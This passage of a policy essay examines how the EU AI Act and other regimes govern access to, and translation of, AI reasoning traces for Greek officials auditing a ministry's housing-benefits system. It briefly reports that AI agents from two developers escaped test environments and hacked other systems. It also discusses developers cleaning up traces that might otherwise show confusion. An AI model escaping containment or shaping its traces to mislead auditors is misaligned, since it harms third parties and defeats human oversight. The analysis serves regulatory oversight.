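Since August 2025, the Act has applied separate rules to developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The developer of the model inside the ministry's system must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request (Article 53). In Osborne Clarke's text, neither Article 53 nor Annex XI, which lists the required contents, has a language requirement. A Greek authority could therefore ask an American developer for the documentation and receive it in English.

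The language rule in this part of the Act covers only the document a non-EU developer uses to appoint its EU representative. If the AI Office requests a copy, the representative must provide it in an official EU language.

Annex XI doesn't require developers to state which language a model reasons in either. They must document the model's size, design, form of inputs and outputs (text or images, for example), training data and energy use. The closest requirement is to describe the key design choices in training and what the model is "designed to optimise for". A developer that rewards its model for reasoning in a particular language, as DeepSeek did, should probably mention the reward there. But if a model reasons in English only as a by-product of training, its developer would have no design choice to report.

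Developers of freely licensed open models don't have to supply this documentation, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to treat it as a systemic risk. An open model may still suit the Greek officials well, because a supplier that runs one on its own computers can save every raw trace, though it has less paperwork to show them.

#### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has much broader powers over these developers. It can request the documentation and any additional information it needs to check compliance (Article 91). If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that refuse. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required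 and the deadline, but neither article specifies a language for the reply.

The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) presents the detailed rules, in force since 10 August, on how developers must give access and how the Commission selects experts. The law firm CMS noted that the draft let the Commission demand source code, model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and access to the computers that run the model. With the weights, the Commission's experts could repeat the Greek test on the raw traces, whereas an ordinary connection might give them only the summaries that customers get.

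A Greek authority can benefit from these powers indirectly. If it can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside, it can ask the AI Office for help. The office must then supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days (Article 75). That paragraph doesn't require a translation. Under the reasoning in the steel case, the office would write its letter in Greek and could attach the developer's documents in English.

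The Model Reports that developers send to the AI Office under the code of practice are less likely to help, because they include only five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Suppose 2% of the questions in an evaluation are in Greek. The chance that at least one of the five samples is Greek is:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

Ten such evaluations would produce one Greek sample on average, and one sample won't tell anybody much about how the model treats Greek speakers.

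#### The first investigations

The Commission may soon use its new powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The companies may have a defence in Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. TNW reported in October that some lawyers think this covers the tests in question. The exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world, but the phrase seems to refer to deliberate trials, so it isn't clear that it covers an escape.

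The Greek officials will learn little about translation from these cases, since the companies work in English, most of the traces are in English, and the Commission has plenty of staff who read it. They could learn whether "additional information" in Article 91 includes raw traces. If the Commission can't get the traces behind the attack on Hugging Face, a small authority has little hope of getting traces from anyone.

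### Outside the EU

American regulators and the models mostly use the same language, English. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the developer shares an English reasoning trace, an auditor in Chicago can read it without translation.

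California's law also makes developers publish which languages a new model supports. A Greek reader could learn from this that a model answers in Greek, but not that it reasons in English while doing so.

At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December. The promise follows from the accord they signed at the White House in September. The auditors will presumably work in English too, as METR does.

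Chinese officials are also fairly well placed to examine Chinese models. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China generally have to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The open-weight models that Zhao and colleagues tested mostly reasoned in Chinese when asked to, so officials wouldn't often need a translator to read the reasoning.

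South Korea and Japan are closer to Greece's position. South Korea's binding AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the country's regulators work in Korean, which models seldom reason in by default. Japan relies mainly on companies' voluntary cooperation, so its officials would more often have to request a reasoning trace than demand one. A trace from a model like the one Jinnai tested would probably contain no Japanese.

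### The housing case under the AI Act

The delay is longer for the Greek officials because their ministry already uses its system. A high-risk system in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date, but one meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The trace that mentions the applicant's surname will probably no longer exist by then.

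The supplier could accidentally bring the date forward by changing the system's design. The recitals of the European Union's amendment confirm that a significant change in design triggers the full duties, but they give no examples. Replacing the model inside the system might well count as a significant change, and suppliers do that often.

It also matters whether the ministry's supplier made the underlying model. If the supplier built its system on another company's model, the Greek authority that supervises AI products deals with the supplier. If one company made both, the amendment makes the AI Office solely responsible for that company, and the Greek authorities supervise only the ministry. They can send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into the matter, and it must tell them within four months whether it will. The AI Office can order the company to explain its system and to keep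 relevant data, which would stop the traces from being lost. But it isn't clear which country would then choose the language under Article 21, or whether the AI Office would want anything other than English.

Suppose the rules already apply and the supplier used another company's model. The authority could demand these in Greek:

- the documentation that shows the system complies, provided that Greece has indicated Greek
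- the declaration of conformity
- the instructions for use, if Greece has decided that they must be in Greek (the authority would probably get these from the ministry)

It could receive these in English:

- the logs, including the reasoning trace if it counts as one
- the technical documentation of the model
- the attachments to anything the AI Office passes on

The trace, by far the most useful item on either list, is on the English one. The officials would have to translate it themselves, but at least the supplier wouldn't choose the wording of the translation.

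These clauses don't specify which version counts if the Greek documentation differs from an English original. The Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information, with lower limits for smaller companies. If a supplier volunteered a Greek trace that mistranslated "flag the name" as "note the name", this might count as incorrect information. The authority would have to consider whether the supplier had been negligent, and a supplier that had used a well-regarded translation program would have a decent argument that it had not been.

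The officials might instead work for a body that protects fundamental rights, such as one that deals with discrimination. Article 77 lets such a body obtain documents "in accessible language" through the authority that supervises AI products. The phrase could mean Greek or plain wording without jargon, and a lawyer for the body would argue that it means both.

Under Article 77, the body can also ask the supervising authority to organise tests of the system if the documents don't show whether discrimination occurred. This may be more useful than a translation, since it gives the officials the permission they need for the test with two surnames, which involves no English.

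Article 86 entitles the applicant herself to a clear explanation from the ministry of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the ministry doesn't have to show her the trace, and an official who relied on the letter could in good faith repeat its statement about the missing document.

The postponement doesn't mention Articles 77 and 86, so both have formally applied since August 2026. But both apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the rules that define those systems. The exemption for systems already in service may also keep the articles from applying. If an official tried to use either article today, the supplier's lawyers would probably raise both objections.

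The amendment's recitals confirm that bodies protecting fundamental rights keep any right to request information directly from companies that they have under EU or national laws other than the AI Act. In December 2026, a Greek body with such a right has a better chance of getting the trace by using that right than by using the AI Act. It should probably ask soon, while the supplier still has the trace.

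## What documentation and translation rules could require

Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the Greek officials should be able to get most of the paperwork in Greek, but they will probably get the reasoning trace in English. Lawmakers could respond by choosing English for all audits, leaving each authority to run its own machine translation, making developers translate, making models reason in the local language, or paying for more auditors who know several languages. Few people have argued for any of these options with reasoning traces in mind. The closest debates are about trade deals, medical devices and safety tests.

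### English for all audits

The European Commission wants governments and the European Parliament to approve trade agreements in English. At present they wait for legally checked versions in all 24 official languages, which can take months. Under the plan, the other versions would follow after ratification. Corlin (2026), in *French blockade looms over Commission’s plan to fast-track trade deals in English*, quotes the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, as saying that the EU has lost almost €300 billion of GDP since 2021 by not having its agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur in place. (Translation explains only part of that delay.)

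Šefčovič later proposed doing the legal work on an agreement with Indonesia in English. That would cut the process from up to two years to one, according to Vesti.az's *Франция и Италия против перехода ЕС на английский язык в торговых сделках* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Euronews' *EU Commission pushes all-English trade deals despite French opposition* (2026) reported that the Commission was still pushing for all-English trade deals in September.

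English also has an advantage for audits because most reasoning traces are already in English. Auditors in Athens, Seoul and Berkeley could discuss the same words without having to wonder what a translator had changed. The EU has already made English the only official language of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

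But many people can't read English well enough. Europokune, a group that promotes Esperanto, cites a study that found only 13% to 45% of EU adults could understand documents the EU published in English alone. Officials probably do better, though even the Spanish trainee teachers with advanced English often missed a plain contradiction. The Commission replies that using one language for technical work is common international practice, and that it will still translate the final agreements.

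This reply works for trade deals because every successful deal is eventually translated, but most AI reasoning traces never will be. Someone has to pick the 20 that matter from 10,000 traces in English, and a reader with weak English will do that badly.

### Machine translation by whoever needs it

An authority that translates the traces itself needs no new law and can start the day it gets them. It also chooses the translation program and the instructions, so the supplier has no say in whether "flag" becomes "note". Lionbridge, a translation company, argues for using such technology in the medical device industry, where the EU may reduce the documents that manufacturers have to write and translate. Lionbridge has an obvious interest in the outcome, but it makes sense to try cheaper translation before giving up on translation.

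The Future of Life Institute publishes AI translations of the code of practice, labels them as such and asks readers to report errors.

Relying on readers to report translation errors suits a public document, because some of its many readers will compare it with the English. A confidential trace may have only one reader, who needs the translation because she can't read the original well, and so may miss the errors. In Athens, a bilingual colleague could probably check a sample in a few days. But the authorities with the least English would then have the most checking to do, while one in Dublin would have none.

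### A duty on developers to translate

Manufacturers of physical products already translate a good deal for the EU market. A table of national rules on medical devices, hosted by MDCPP, shows that the Czech Republic requires some documents in Czech but accepts others in Slovak or English. Rules could similarly require AI suppliers to translate their documentation. The Greek ministry pays the supplier, which can include translation in its price and should know what its own technical terms mean. One Greek version would also serve the authorities in Cyprus.

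The supplier would be choosing the words that describe its own failures, however, so the authority would need the original as well.

A supplier that had to translate every trace it kept could save money by keeping fewer traces or training its model to write shorter ones. A rule could avoid this by specifying which traces the supplier must keep and requiring it to translate only short documents, but then somebody else would have to translate the traces.

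### A duty to reason in the local language

Nobody seems to have proposed a legal duty for models to reason in the user's language, but one developer has advertised the benefits. Mistral AI's *Magistral* (2025), the French company's announcement of its first reasoning model, promised a traceable thought process in the user's language and said this would help customers in law, finance, healthcare and government meet compliance requirements. If a model reasons in Greek, Greek officials need no translator to read the trace, and an applicant could read it too if she were given access.

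Mistral listed eight languages that the model reasoned in especially well, and Greek was not one of them. According to Mistral AI's documentation, the default instructions tell the model to write its thoughts in the language of the input. A customer's own instructions replace the default ones, so the ministry's supplier could accidentally stop the model from reasoning in Greek.

Some recent evidence comes from a setting fairly similar to the housing case. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) had a Qwen model answer German questions by searching German documents, much as a benefits system might look up the rules. Making the model reason in the language of the documents helped, but making it reason in German did no better than letting it reason in English, which it used by default.

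In one example, the model dropped the umlaut from the river name Südask when it reasoned in English but kept it when it reasoned in German. Greek names could change more, because the model would have to write them in a different alphabet. It could write the surname Χατζής as Hatzis or Chatzis, and an official who searched the English traces for one spelling would miss those that used the other.

A reasoning trace written in Greek may not use Greek concepts, though. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) warns that reasoning in a language other than English may read coherently while relying on English-centred concepts. For example, the model might write *filoxenoúmeni* correctly throughout and still treat the applicant as a short-term guest.

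Changing the language a model reasons in may also change its reasoning. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model given the same moral dilemma reasoned from first principles in English, but in Korean it used contractarianism, which bases morality on what people would agree to. This could be an improvement if the model picks up local values, but the authority would have to test the Greek-reasoning version as a new system.

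### Public money for multilingual auditors

The industry body Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) covers tests of whether models could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, or carry out a cyberattack. It calls for more people with both technical expertise and native fluency, and for shared infrastructure for testing in many languages. It suggests public AI institutes as partners because they can bring together local experts and provide secure facilities.

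A shared team would also make sense for reading traces. A Greek authority may need a specialist for only a few weeks a year, which is too little work to justify hiring one or to keep her skills current. Several authorities could share her, and she would learn from each case which of a particular model's odd phrases are harmless.

Such teams take a long time to build. According to European Movement Ireland's *Irish and Multilingualism in the EU*, the EU institutions had 58 Irish-language staff in 2015 and 200 in 2022, when they started translating all legislation into Irish. In 2024 the European Parliament voted to keep an exemption from full Irish interpretation in its committees, partly because of limited resources. An audit team could be much smaller, but it would also need people who understand AI.

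Money for staff wouldn't be enough if the team depended on someone else for access to models and computing power. Adan and colleagues therefore recommend that every participant in joint tests get direct access to both, on written terms that last several years. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build. None of the twelve African projects documented a lasting arrangement that combined its own computers, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. Kenya's public institute has the team and the mandate, but there is no public record of dedicated computing power.

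### Duties concerning the original trace

Lawmakers would have to turn whichever approach they prefer into specific duties. The most useful would probably be duties to preserve the AI's reasoning trace, since nobody can translate or check a trace that no longer exists.

Torsten Volk, a technology analyst, told TechTarget that auditors care about completeness, not elegance. That suggests treating the original trace, in whatever language the model wrote it, as the authentic text. A mistranslation of "flag the name" would then have no legal weight, just as a French translation couldn't replace an Italian telex in the steel case.

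The supplier would have to keep the trace for as long as the applicant can challenge the decision, which may be longer than the six months in the AI Act, and be able to show that nobody had altered it. It could do this by sending the authority a hash of each trace, a short code calculated from the text, as soon as the model finishes the trace. Changing a single letter of the text changes the hash. The authority could learn almost nothing about the contents from the hash, but could use it later to check that it had received the same text. It couldn't detect changes that someone, or the model itself, made before the hash was calculated. No regulator seems to have proposed this for reasoning traces.

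The supplier could also record the language of each sentence in the trace, which would show every switch. This takes little work, but the supplier has to explain in the record how it classified the sentences. *Mind the Cap* (2026) used a language-identification program to check traces that a Qwen model was supposed to write in Swahili. When only the program's main label for Swahili counted, 85.8% of the traces passed. When its label for Congo Swahili also counted, 94.1% of the same traces passed.

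The researchers had another language model check a sample of 20 Swahili traces, and required it to agree with the program on at least 90% of them. With the first rule the two agreed on 75%, and with the second on exactly 90%, or 18 out of 20. A sample of 20 is too small to settle much. If the true rate of agreement were only 75%, the chance of at least 18 matches would still be about 9%:

190 × 0.75¹⁸ × 0.25² + 20 × 0.75¹⁹ × 0.25 + 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.09

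The planned human check had not yet taken place. A supplier that reports a figure for language compliance should therefore also report the rule it used, its sample size and whether a person checked the sample.

### Duties concerning translations

The rules could first require translations to be labeled as translations. The book *English and Translation in the European Union* finds that EU bodies increasingly publish documents only in English, and that their translations carry no label. A Greek reader of one of these translations has no reason to suspect that another version exists. For an AI reasoning trace translated into Greek, the label should name the translation program and its version, state whether a person revised the result, and give the measured error rate for Greek.

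An average over many languages wouldn't be enough. If a program lost 0.6% of passages in 23 languages and 10% in Greek, its average would still be about 1%:

(23 × 0.6 + 10) / 24 ≈ 0.99

For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by language and validating automated graders separately in each language. The same should apply to translation programs.

A bilingual person would have to measure the error rate, using about 300 random passages and a few hundred planted remarks of the kind that matter. The authority should choose the passages itself, because a supplier could pick easy ones.

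Incident reports and summaries are short enough for the supplier to provide in Greek. They should quote the important passages in both languages and list the traces they cover. Otherwise, officials could easily trust a summary too much, as the readers in Bhambri and colleagues' experiment seem to have done.

A glossary would give one agreed Greek translation for each word that recurs in traces, such as "flag". This could correct repeated errors that random checks miss. If the program had obscured all 20 telling passages by translating "flag" as the Greek for "note", a single correction could restore them. A wrong entry would spread an error just as widely, so the developer should explain how its model uses each English word, and Greek officials should choose the translation. Some phrases, like "disclaim illusion watchers", should stay in English with a note that nobody knows what they mean.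 Nobody seems to have tested glossaries on reasoning traces.

### A right to run tests again

The officials could learn a good deal without translation if they had the right to test the system in Greek. In the exercise on ten languages, Japan reran the Japanese tests and Australia reran the Chinese ones, on slightly different computing setups from Singapore's. Vij and colleagues put the prompts and measures into an open-source testing tool, so other institutes can use them.

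The tests have to suit the country as well as the language. Vij and colleagues warn that leaving English names in translated prompts mixes two languages and makes the tests less effective, so the two surnames should be in Greek letters. When Lee and colleagues adapted their moral dilemmas for Korea, they had native speakers replace references to Amazon with Korean companies such as Naver. Greek officials would similarly have to write applications that resemble those the ministry receives.

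If one surname led to more refusals, the authority would still want to see the trace. It might show whether the model reacted to the surname itself or to something it wrongly inferred from the surname, such as the applicant's residence status.

### What one scheme would cost

Suppose an automated grader reduces the ministry's 10,000 traces to 300 long ones, averaging 3,000 words, and the 20 telling traces are among them. That makes 900,000 words. If a human translator charges €0.15 a word, translating all of them costs:

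900,000 × €0.15 = €135,000

The assumed rate is not excessive. ALPAC's freelancers cost $21.60 per 1,000 words in the 1960s, and American prices have risen about tenfold since, so the equivalent today is roughly $0.22 a word. Two translators working at 2,000 words a day would need about a year to do the work.

For machine translation, suppose that English takes 1.3 tokens a word and Greek 2.4 times as many. The program would read about 1.2 million tokens and write about 2.8 million. At assumed prices of €2 per million tokens read and €10 per million written, the cost is:

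1.2 × €2 + 2.8 × €10 ≈ €30

Even if the real prices were ten times higher, the bill would be only €300. The authority could then spend most of its money on people:

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Machine translation of all 300 traces | €30 |
| Three days to check 300 random passages, at €400 a day | €1,200 |
| Six days to plant 300 remarks and count how many survive | €2,400 |
| Human translation of the 20 telling traces | €9,000 |
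| Total | €12,630 |

This is less than a tenth of the cost of translating everything by hand. The officials could also save most of the €9,000 by having only the important passages translated and attaching the rest in English. But they would need to find those passages first, and the scheme can't recover any traces that the grader missed.

If an EU body wanted the same 300 traces in the 23 official languages other than English, human translation would cost about €3.1 million and the mixed scheme about €290,000. At 300 words a page, the traces come to 3,000 pages in each language, or 69,000 in all. The Robert Schuman Foundation reports that the Commission translates 2.2 million pages a year, so the traces from one system in one ministry would equal about 3% of its annual work.

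### Difficulties

The mixed scheme relies on good machine translation, so it would fail in a language like Maasai, which programs still translate very badly. Bilingual people who can also follow technical reasoning may be very scarce. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers for safety tests, with full coverage for some languages, basic coverage for others and a minimum standard for the rest. Translation rules could use similar tiers. For the smallest languages, paying someone to read the English traces and explain them aloud to the officials may be better than paying for a poor written translation.

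In an emergency, when an authority has to decide within hours whether to suspend a system, it should immediately get the English traces and an unchecked machine translation, clearly labelled as such. Checked translations can follow later, but before any fine. Respondents to a consultation by the European Ombudsman suggested that the EU take urgency into account when choosing languages. They also thought information should be available in the languages of the people it concerns, which supports giving the applicant a proper Greek version later.

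Translation also exposes secrets to more people. The Frontier Model Forum warns about leaks through unvetted translators and translation services. Export controls may prevent some people from seeing a document about dangerous capabilities. An authority can reduce the risk of leaks by running an open-weight translation model on its own computers, though it might have to accept a weaker model.

Countries could also make conflicting demands. According to Vesti.az, French officials argue that their constitution doesn't let France accept obligations in documents that aren't in French. This matters for a treaty or a fine, but evidence can stay in its original language. A duty on models to reason in the local language would cause more trouble. If a Portuguese speaker applied for a Greek benefit, the model might have to reason in Portuguese for her or in Greek for the officials. A supplier active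 in 24 languages might also have to test 24 slightly different versions of its system.

The last risk is that developers train models to produce traces that read well. Emmons and colleagues advise against using their own legibility score in training, because a measure often stops being reliable once people try to maximise it. Since a trace in a different language from the prompt scores zero, a law that demanded high scores would reward developers for getting rid of English traces when the prompt is in another language, and they might remove useful signs of confusion in the process.

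OpenAI's policy suggests a partial solution. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* quotes the company as saying that its model "can think freely" before software makes a readable version. The same separation could help an auditor if she received both the original trace and the readable version. Lawmakers could also require developers to disclose any reward they apply to the trace itself. But translation rules can't remove a company's incentive to clean up traces that officials may use as evidence against it.

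### Frontier models and products for one agency

A frontier model (one of the most capable available) serves people in many countries, so no single authority can sensibly choose the language it reasons in. Its developer could keep the original reasoning traces, record their languages and provide incident reports in the affected countries' languages. A shared team with secure access could do most of the reading. Such a team is especially important for tests of dangerous capabilities, because sending those traces to 27 national authorities would make a leak much more likely.

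The ministry's system has one customer, its applicants and officials mostly use Greek, and it does a narrow task that the authority can test thoroughly. Greek reasoning is therefore a realistic option if the Greek version makes decisions as good as the English version's. The supplier could compare the two versions on old applications before the ministry switched. If the Greek version did worse, the ministry could keep the English one and pay for checked translations.

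The ministry can also use its next contract renewal, without a new law, to require the supplier to keep every raw trace, record its language, deposit a hash with the authority and let the officials run tests with invented applicants. If the supplier uses a closed model and its developer refuses to provide the raw traces, the ministry could choose an open-weight model instead.
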